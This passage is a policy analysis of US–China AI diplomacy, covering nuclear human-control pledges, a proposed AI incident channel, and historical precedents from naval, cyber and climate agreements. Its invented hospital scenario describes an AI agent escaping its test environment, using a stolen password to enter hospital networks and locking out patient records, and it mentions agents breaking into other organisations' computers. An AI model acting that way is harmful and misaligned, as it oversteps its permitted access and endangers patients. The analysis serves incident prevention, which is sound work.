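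In conventional war, by contrast, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to reduce the human role and to suspect that the other already has. Speed is one of the main things the two armies are competing over, although Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". An unverified pledge on conventional operations would probably be the first to be broken in a crisis.

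A pledge can still help before that point. An officer who thinks a new targeting system leaves too little time for review can cite the president's commitment, which carries more weight than a personal opinion. After a suspicious attack, the other government can ask whether the agreed standard was followed. Leaders have found unverifiable statements useful before, including Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won.

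The main risk is reading too much into the Lima sentence. An American planner who remembers it as "China keeps humans in control of its nuclear forces" might assume that a person checks every Chinese missile warning, which Xi never promised. Anyone who cites the sentence should quote it in full.

Officials could reduce the uncertainty without inspections. Each side could describe in writing which steps in its nuclear chain always need a human, or the two could work through a hypothetical false alarm together. They could start with their armed forces' working group on crisis communication and prevention, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed how to avoid misjudging each other, according to *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) from China's Ministry of National Defense. The ministry's summary does not mention AI, but the people who would handle a false alarm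 are more likely to be in that group than in a delegation of trade officials.

The most useful next statement would extend the Lima commitment from the decision to launch nuclear weapons to the warning behind that decision. The two presidents could promise not to order a nuclear launch on a warning that only software had assessed. Neither could verify the other's promise, but both would have a strong interest in keeping it, and it would give their armed forces a reason to preserve a second source of information, like the one Petrov had. If Trump's "joint guardrails" are ever written down, this promise would be a good first one.

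## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. They have not yet published details of how it will work. Officials still have to require companies in their own countries to report incidents, define what counts as an incident, name the contacts on each side, decide what a message contains and how quickly it is sent, protect secrets, test the channel and review its use.

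Installing the equipment for a channel is easier than getting calls answered. The United States and China already have several crisis lines, and Chinese officials have repeatedly left American calls unanswered.

### How earlier crisis lines fared

The usual model for an AI incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. According to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), Soviet diplomats in Washington had been handing their telegrams to a messenger, and their ambassador later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

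The new link was a pair of teleprinters rather than a red telephone. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, pointed out that text kept leaders from relying too heavily on live translation. Leaders used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967, and The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* adds the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say it was used dozens of times in total. It is hard to know how much the link helped, because most crisis messages are secret and, as Ruhl noted, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

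The American and Chinese presidents have had a phone link since 1998. The next year American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, though the two pairs of authors may be describing different calls.

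The American and Chinese armed forces agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008, but used it only four times up to 2014, according to a count cited by Stokes and Cooper. The link helped in autumn 2020, when the Chinese army feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call over the link. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, China's defence ministry confirmed that its minister, Wei Fenghe, had declined the call, and said that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for talking.

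The closest precedent for an AI channel is a US–China hotline on cybercrime. Freeman and McFarland date it to 2016, but Stokes and Cooper wrote four years later that hopes for it seemed to have collapsed, along with the rest of the two countries' cyber cooperation.

Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese leaders consult one another before anyone replies to a foreign government, so two generals cannot settle a problem by phone. Junior officials who spoke to Americans on their own could also face accusations of foreign influence. The procedure is slow, too. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists separate stages for notifying the other side, agreeing to talk and scheduling the call, with a 48-hour window for a response.

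Silence can also be deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University has written that China refuses and delays calls in order to show resolve and exert pressure. The Jamestown Foundation interprets a refusal as a sign that Chinese leaders do not expect the crisis to escalate. This fits both 2020, when they feared an attack and talked, and 2023, when they did neither. But a refusal should not reassure American officials much, because Chinese leaders could be wrong about the danger.

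China does use some fast hotlines. At least six connect Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, so battalion and brigade commanders can call each other at once. Both armies have an immediate reason to answer because their troops clash there. An AI channel might work similarly if technical staff with a narrow, practical job ran it.

### Whether a crisis line encourages risky conduct

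According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". If American commanders know that a phone call can calm the situation after a collision, they may fly closer to the Chinese coast. Beijing wants them to stay away, so from its point of view a hotline helps to legitimise the flights.

The logic goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining under the threat of nuclear war. He argued that confrontations deter people partly because neither side fully controls what happens next. Making accidental escalation less likely can therefore make it less risky to start a confrontation. Stokes and Cooper accept this and apply it to Beijing as well. If a channel reassured Chinese leaders that the US would not escalate, they might put more pressure on weaker neighbours.

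There are three good replies in the case of AI:

- No government chooses to have an AI system malfunction, as it chooses to send a patrol. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, so using it would not legitimise any American military activity.
- China faces the same danger. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Bessent also said that a Chinese model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported for Axios. The plan is better evidence, since Bessent has an interest in presenting Beijing as willing.
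- A notice need not excuse anything. The two governments could agree that a message is neither an apology nor a bar to compensation, so that a careless company or agency would gain little from sending one.

Freeman and McFarland also want Washington to keep crisis lines, but they recommend expecting less from them and building channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend in a crisis. A harder problem is that a government could carry out a cyberattack and then report it as an AI accident.

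### A hypothetical hospital case

The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted his warning before the Shenzhen meeting. The following case is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

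Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent overnight. The agent escapes its test environment, uses a stolen password to enter a network shared by 12 hospitals in a Chinese province, and locks staff out of patient records. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals. Within an hour, Chinese technicians trace the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia.

When a disruption is traced to American computers, officials in Beijing have to judge whether it was an attack by the American government or an accident. Suppose they expect 60 out of 100 such disruptions to be state attacks and 40 to be accidents. Without a message from Washington, they would put the chance of an attack at 60%.

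Now suppose the channel works. Beijing expects Washington to report 32 of the 40 accidents promptly and to miss the other eight, because a company hid the problem or did not notice it. It also expects Washington to falsely report six of the 60 attacks as accidents. Six of the 38 disruptions with a notice are then attacks, so if a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 16%. If no notice arrives, the chance rises to about 87%, because 54 of the remaining 62 disruptions are attacks.

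If one government promptly reports an AI accident, the other is much less likely to misread it. But once a channel exists, failing to report an accident is more alarming than it would be without one, so both governments have to make sure real accidents are reported through it.

Trust matters just as much. If Beijing expected Washington to lie about 48 of the 60 attacks, a notice would leave its estimate of the chance of an attack at 60%. Fortune reported that Chinese leaders already suspect Americans of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, so the notice has to contain something Beijing can check.

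### Step 1: make companies report at home

The US government cannot warn China about an accident it has not heard of, so Paul Triolo, the consultant who spoke to VOA, puts domestic reporting first. Both countries require some reporting, but neither country's rules fit the hospital case well.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Under both laws, developers report to state officials, who will not operate a channel to Beijing. California may pass its reports to the federal government but does not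 have to.

Federal oversight is looser. Bessent told Axios in October that the government's reviews of AI models were voluntary. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the state duties may not last.

China's rules set shorter deadlines but apply mainly to the organisation whose network has been hit. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates AI, has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The hospitals would have to report, but a Chinese AI company whose agent had damaged a network abroad might not have to.

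In the hospital case, the Chinese government could know about the damage by morning, while the American company would still have two weeks to tell an office in California. If the countries were reversed, the Chinese company might have no clear duty to tell anyone.

The governments could close this gap with a law, contracts with the largest developers, or voluntary promises. A law is best, because a company has the strongest reason to ignore a promise when it has just caused an accident. The law could require developers to tell one national agency within four hours of learning that their system had entered or disrupted a computer network abroad, whether or not anyone was hurt.

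Companies are still likely to conceal incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese AI companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to the Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). American companies also have reason to fear lawsuits. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for the two countries, would protect anyone who reports an incident from penalties. Some form of this protection is sensible if it covers only the act of reporting, so that a company could not escape responsibility for harm by admitting it quickly.

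Elmgren and Koh argue against waiting until domestic reporting is complete, because the risks are growing and the channel will take time to build. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, already has agreements with major American developers to test their models before release. It could ask those companies for incident reports while Congress considers a law.

### Step 2: define an incident and set a threshold

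The experts who spoke to VOA differ on which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to online systems in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

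Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Stanciuc reported that Washington's September proposal was for incidents that amount to national security events, a standard that leaves much to the sender's judgement.

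In the hospital case, the agent would meet Triolo's test when it used the password and Chan's when staff lost the patient records. The incident might not count as a national security event until someone senior decided it did, perhaps the next day.

The table shows what different thresholds would mean for one country's agents. These numbers are invented too.

| Send a notice when an agent... | Notices a year | Likely result |
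|---|---|---|
| enters any outside system without permission | 2,000 | Five or six a day, so urgent ones wait in a queue |
| enters a system in the other country | 120 | Two or three a week, most of them minor |
| disrupts an essential service there, or could soon do so | 15 | About one a month |
| kills someone there or causes a national emergency | 0.2 | One every five years, often too late |

If each notice takes three hours to assess, 2,000 a year means more than 16 hours of work every day. Tired staff would start skimming and might mistake the hospital notice for another harmless intrusion. At the other extreme, no notice would go out in the first hours of the hospital case because nobody had yet died. Staff would also get so little practice that they might handle a real notice badly.

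Disruption of an essential service is the best threshold for urgent notices. The words "or could soon do so" matter because the American company can see what its agent is doing but may not know what has stopped working in China. The remaining 105 intrusions into the other country's systems could go into a monthly list, which would give staff on both sides a reason to talk regularly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates ongoing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of an incident.

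Sisson's category of deliberate attacks needs a limit, because a government might report that criminals had used one of its companies' models but would be very unlikely to report its own attack. For this reason, Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for incidents that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state.

If the channel fails, it will probably be because a government plays down its own incident to keep it below the threshold. A shared vocabulary like the one Liu Chong proposed would make this harder, especially with a dozen agreed examples. The affected country should also be able to ask "Is this yours?" without proving that the incident meets the threshold. In the hospital case, the Chinese side would probably be the first to have a reason to write.

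### Step 3: name the people at each end

The line could connect leaders, military officers, diplomats or technical agencies. Leaders can make decisions but cannot interpret server logs, and a call between presidents turns a technical fault into a political event. China has often suspended military contacts during disputes, so Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies. They suggest the State Department could lead with CAISI's support, while China's foreign ministry works with the CAC. Alternatively, the CAC could lead on the Chinese side, which would bring in technical staff sooner.

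In both countries, people with technical knowledge often lack authority, and those with authority often cannot evaluate a frontier model, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The technical staff Triolo has in mind would therefore need written permission to acknowledge a message and send basic facts without asking a minister first. Otherwise the Chinese duty officer would probably wait for instructions, as Chinese officials have done in earlier crises.

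The governments should match offices by what they do rather than by title. Some Americans have proposed linking the US National Security Council with China's National Security Commission, but Stokes and Cooper pointed out that the Chinese body mainly handles domestic security. A better example is a space hotline announced in 2015, which connected an American operations centre to a Chinese technical institute. Before that, the centre's warnings about possible satellite collisions went through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese contact.

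Leaders still have to hear about the worst cases. Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident affecting a province's hospitals would probably fall just short of that threshold. The duty officers could handle the first exchange and inform their ministers at once, and the ministers could decide whether to alert anyone else.

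### Step 4: fix the message and the time limit

Text is safer than voice for this channel because it leaves a record, gives translators time and lets a cautious official check the wording, though voice is faster for two people who share a language. Freeman and McFarland also report Ruhl's proposal for a text system that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything.

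A first notice in the hospital case could contain six points:

- An AI agent run by an American company entered the hospital network at about 02:10 Beijing time.
- The company did not intend this, and no American agency ordered it.
- The company shut down the agent's servers at 04:30, but copies may still be running elsewhere.
- The agent used the attached internet addresses and login account, which the hospitals should block.
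- The company does not yet know how the agent got the password.
- The next message will follow by 07:00, even if there is no news.

The addresses and account details do the most to make this notice believable, because Chinese technicians can block those addresses and accounts and see whether the intrusion stops. A government using an accident as a cover story would have to give up its own access to the network, which discourages lying. It might still lie if it had already finished the job and no longer needed access.

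The governments could require the national agency to send the first notice within one hour of learning of an incident, and the other side to acknowledge it within 15 minutes. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. By then, the hospital agent could have spread or Beijing could have retaliated.

Lawyers and ministers will want to wait for certainty, so a one-hour limit for reporting an incident will probably fail if they have to approve every sentence. A standard form with a space for what the sender doesn't know would help, and it would also let the sender correct an early mistake without seeming to have lied.

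### Step 5: protect sensitive information

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An incident notice reveals that a company's controls failed, and a detailed notice could show a rival government how to make them fail again.

The simplest protection is to send little information. The Chinese hospitals need to know how to recognise and stop the agent, but they do not need its model weights or the company's training methods. Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Elmgren and Koh would also exclude intelligence exchange and arguments about blame from the channel.

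But a notice with too little detail is useless. If the agent got in through a flaw in widely used software, hiding the flaw would leave other hospitals exposed, while describing it would let Chinese intelligence agencies exploit it elsewhere. The two governments could agree to tell the software's maker first and let it release a fix. That would still take days, so the duty officers would sometimes have to describe the flaw before the fix was ready.

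The US and China could also promise not to use notices to justify trade restrictions or to embarrass the sender in public. Neither side could enforce that promise, and Bessent's Treasury is involved in both the AI dialogue and chip restrictions. One leaked or misused notice would probably make companies on both sides stop cooperating, and that risk is a better reason to expect restraint than the promise itself.

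### Step 6: test the line

American and Soviet operators tested the Moscow link every hour by exchanging literary passages and other harmless text. An AI channel could have an automatic daily message, a monthly exchange between duty officers and a yearly exercise on a case like the hospitals. The daily message would confirm that the equipment works, but only the exercise would show whether a Chinese officer is allowed to reply at three in the morning or whether an American company answers its emergency number.

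Exercises should include a notice that turns out to be wrong, an unanswered message and an incident in the middle of a trade dispute. Tests should not follow a public timetable, because either government could then cancel one in protest. If Beijing or Washington stopped answering routine tests, the other would at least find out before an emergency.

The channel should also have a backup route. In the early 1970s, before direct talks began, China often passed messages through third parties, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). A neutral government could similarly forward a notice if the main line failed. This would be slower and would let another country see the message, so it should be the last resort.

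### Step 7: review how the line was used

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue in which the two countries would develop definitions and notification procedures, and would consult and conduct a review after each incident. They modelled the dialogue on the regular talks that American and Chinese military officers have held about safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

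The reviewers could meet every three months with a short record of each notice, showing when the company learned of the problem, when it told its government, when the government sent the notice and when the other side acknowledged it. In the hospital case, they might find that the company took three hours to tell its government, which then took only 20 minutes to send the notice, so the next change should be to the company's reporting duty.

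The two governments should also look for incidents that were never reported through the channel. Journalists, security companies and hospitals will find some. If there are many, the reporting threshold is too high or companies are hiding incidents. If many notices needed no action, that suggests the threshold is too low.

A review could turn into an argument about blame or compensation, which diplomats can have separately. The technical staff should focus on why a warning came late, and they should have permission to change the form or the threshold without waiting for another summit.

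## What earlier great-power talks achieved

Great powers have sometimes changed their behaviour after making promises that nobody could enforce. American and Soviet warships harassed each other less after 1972, and Chinese hackers broke into fewer American companies in the years around 2015. In both cases, other causes may explain part of the change. China has broken off talks with the United States at least three times since 2014 in protest at US actions.

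### Why a promise can matter without enforcement

A promise between great powers can change what they do, even though no court can enforce it, if each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI development or race ahead with it. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets. Higher is better, and the numbers are invented.

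**Assurance game**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each side does best by copying the other. If Washington sees a 50% chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so it races. If a Chinese announcement raises that chance to 80%, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so Washington holds back. Holding back becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds two-thirds. Beijing makes the same calculation, so two credible announcements can move both countries from racing, the worst shared outcome, to holding back, the best one.

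Now raise the reward for racing alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else unchanged.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Washington now does better by racing, whatever China does and even if it fully believes a Chinese promise of restraint. Beijing reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Changing this outcome requires changing the payoffs. A 2-point penalty for breaking a promise the other side kept would cut the reward for racing alone from 5 back to 3, which restores the assurance game. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a government that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation next year.

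Even in the assurance game, there is a reason to distrust announcements. An American government that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if China holds back and only 2 if China races, so it would promise restraint whatever it intended. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes the dispute this caused among economists. Robert Aumann conjectured that such a promise conveys no information about what a player will do, while Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would still bring players to the better outcome.

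Laboratory experiments give each side some support. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* reports that in a well-known 1992 experiment, where one player could send the other a message, only 65% of outcomes were the best available to the pair. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found that players who could not talk settled on the worse outcome and that talking moved them towards the better one. But the benefit depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when each player had Aumann's reason to mislead the other.

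Past conduct can be more convincing than a message. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared, in experimental games, the effect of messages with that of seeing what the other player had done in the previous round. Seeing the action worked better in games where players had good reason to doubt the messages. Experimental subjects don't answer to parliaments or armies, so these results are little help in judging how much a summit promise is worth. But they suggest that a government with a poor record will need more than another promise to be believed.

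### Which game the AI race resembles

Several researchers have argued that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes for each country in the same order as the assurance table, from best to worst: holding back together, racing alone, racing together, and holding back alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual reason for racing, the prospect that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, is also the reason to avoid a race. Nuclear-armed rivals might attack before the system was finished, and a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of.

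Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think the answer depends on circumstances. In their model, two states each pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The researchers vary the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. Four results are possible:

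- If both states think a loss of control would be terrible enough, they pause without needing to trust each other.
- If they think it would be less serious than falling behind, both race. The temptation is greatest when they are almost level.
- Between these, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, so diplomatic signals can decide the outcome.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

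An announcement therefore helps in only one of the four situations. The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, who may be wrong. The two governments may also weigh the danger quite differently from the people who built the model. Trump's remark that whoever wins super intelligence wins suggests he sees a very large advantage in coming first, which would favour racing.

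But negotiators can treat separate AI issues as separate games. Neither government gains when criminals steal a powerful model or an AI agent accidentally damages a hospital, so preventing such incidents may be an assurance game even if the wider race is a prisoner's dilemma. An announcement without enforcement is more likely to work for these issues than for limits on training.

### How a norm spreads beyond the first governments

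The two tables leave out every other country. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how a norm spreads from a few governments to most of them. Advocates first persuade some governments to adopt it. For example, after the Swiss banker Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, he campaigned to protect army medics and the wounded, and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and many others adopt it quickly, partly to conform and be well thought of. In the last stage, officials follow it out of habit and hardly discuss it.

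Women's suffrage fits this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have accepted it, which today would be about 65 of the United Nations' 193 members.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, great powers matter most when they do what the norm restricts. They call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France both made landmines, and their decision in 1997 to support a ban may have helped it spread. More than 120 governments signed the treaty that December, although the United States refused. A norm about testing frontier AI models would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies make most of them.

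Great-power support is not always necessary, though, and never sufficient. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. If the United States and China agreed on an AI norm, they would be only two of the roughly 65 countries the theory requires, and some governments might resist it because those two had written it.

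Finnemore and Sikkink also wrote that norms tend to work better when they are clear and specific, since governments can then agree on what violates them. They added that people who often work together on technical tasks may come to trust each other and share expectations, even if nobody set out to create a norm. They suggested that confidence-building measures might work this way, which would be a reason to value regular meetings that produce no headlines.

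The theory describes the past much better than it predicts the future. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why tipping happens or shown how to predict it. Most of their examples are norms that succeeded, but they mention the international campaign against alcohol, which failed even though many of its organisers had also worked for women's suffrage and against slavery.

A norm can exist even when a government breaks it. When the American government explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it was breaking the emerging norm against them but also acknowledging it, since otherwise it would have had no need to explain. So when a government is accused of breaking an AI commitment, the excuse it chooses will be useful evidence of whether it accepts the norm.

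### Warships after 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In 1968 the United States proposed talks on safety at sea, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

The leaders of the US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Each side had to give three to five days' warning of dangerous activities at sea. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Officers reported problems through their naval attachés and met once a year to review them.

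Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in 1985, although public figures on incidents were incomplete because the navies kept most of the records to themselves. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters there, and settled the legal question in 1989.

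Better relations might explain the change just as well. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed their first strategic arms agreements the day after the naval agreement, and the United States was withdrawing from Vietnam. The Soviet Union had also built a large ocean-going navy, so it had more ships to lose. But relations were bad again by the early 1980s, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and shot down a Korean airliner. Both navies still used the agreement then, which suggests that it contributed to the change.

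A later US–China arrangement shows how much the results of such agreements depend on what each side wants. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for safe encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. But in October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. As with hotlines, China may have preferred to keep the risk to discourage American surveillance near its coast. Soviet commanders wanted to sail the same oceans as the Americans, so they had more reason to want rules that protected both fleets.

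### Commercial hacking after 2015

Stealing trade secrets looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. A government whose hackers steal the design of a jet engine gains whether or not the other side steals too. The American government said that it spied for national security and did not pass secrets to American companies, so a ban on commercial theft would not have required it to stop anything it admitted to doing.

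The United States had already put pressure on China over hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In late August 2015, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Within two weeks, Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, ahead of his own state visit.

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. They also agreed to ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year.

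FireEye, an American security company, released the most detailed public evidence in June 2016. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. The company saw about 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. After the pledge, 13 of the groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan.

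But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye offered other reasons for it, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption, public exposure of Chinese hackers and the threat of American action. Soldiers who had been stealing secrets for private profit, for example, would have had reason to stop once their commanders came under investigation. The remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected.

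The improvement didn't last, according to the American government. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese commercial cyber theft had continued. The next month, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this broke the 2015 promise. China denied the accusation. A trade war was under way, so Washington had a reason to publicise it, but the charges described specific hacking campaigns over several years.

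A plausible reading is that the charges and threatened sanctions gave China more to lose from theft, and the pledge let Xi avoid sanctions by promising something his government was already partly doing. When relations worsened, China had less to gain from keeping the pledge. The evidence fits the prisoner's dilemma better than it fits an explanation based on trust, although nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its officials told the hackers.

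The norm spread quickly in official commitments. Britain secured a similar promise from China in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted one in November. China's later denials also fit what Finnemore and Sikkink would look for as evidence of a norm, since Beijing rejected the accusation rather than defending commercial theft as normal. The norm may therefore have lasted longer than compliance with it.

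### The climate announcement and the Paris Agreement

The United States and China had blocked each other on climate change for years, since each could cite the other's inaction as a reason not to act. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that required emissions cuts from rich countries alone, while Chinese diplomats argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first.

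The United States and China set up a working group on climate change in 2013, and after months of private negotiation Obama and Xi announced targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither country could punish the other for missing its targets.

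There is unusually good evidence that the US–China climate announcement of November 2014 influenced a global agreement. The announcement said that countries' responsibilities should reflect "different national circumstances", which softened the old division between rich and developing countries. Negotiators used the same phrase at the UN conference in Lima a month later and in the Paris Agreement of December 2015. The United States and China formally joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016. It could not take effect until countries responsible for 55% of global emissions had joined, and these two accounted for about 38%. It took effect that November.

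The announcement was one of several reasons the Paris conference succeeded. Governments had already agreed in 2013 that each would set its own target, and French diplomats ran the conference skilfully. China also had domestic reasons to burn less coal, including severe air pollution in its cities and the falling cost of solar panels. The Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, when the two countries were at odds, which suggests that their agreement mattered. But this is only one comparison, and much else had changed by 2015.

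The effect on emissions is harder to see. Chinese emissions went on rising for years after 2016, and the Rhodium Group, a research company, estimates that American emissions in 2024 were still only about 20% below their 2005 level. The talks had more influence on the text of the Paris Agreement than on American emissions. Trump has taken the United States out of the agreement twice, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, but most other governments have stayed in the agreement that the two powers helped to start.

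### The nuclear war sentence, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Reagan said in his 1984 State of the Union address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). He and Gorbachev included the sentence in their joint statement after meeting in Geneva in November 1985. They also promised not to seek military superiority, called for faster progress in the arms control talks already under way, and agreed to meet again. In 1987 they signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles.

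The sentence probably did not cause the treaty. Gorbachev had taken power eight months before Geneva and wanted to spend less on weapons, and negotiators had been meeting since March. Still, the sentence gave Soviet officials who favoured cuts their leader's words to quote. It is very hard to separate the statement's effect from that of the negotiators, proposals and further summit that came with it.

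Later leaders repeated the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but did less to back it up. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France affirmed it in a joint statement in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The statement did not stop him from making nuclear threats. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but it already had strong reasons not to before the statement.

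The Shenzhen declaration is short, and both American and Chinese official sites carry it. Xinhua's English version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points, the last of which contains the nuclear sentence and the promised dialogue. None mentions AI. The White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), lists Trump first and Xi last. Ozimek found that the order of the names was the main difference between the three governments' published versions.

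The declaration lacks much of what made the 1985 statement useful. The leaders did not repeat the promise about military superiority, and they set no date for the dialogue. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), while Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. With no date or named leads, the promised dialogue is only at stage 2 of the six-stage scale.

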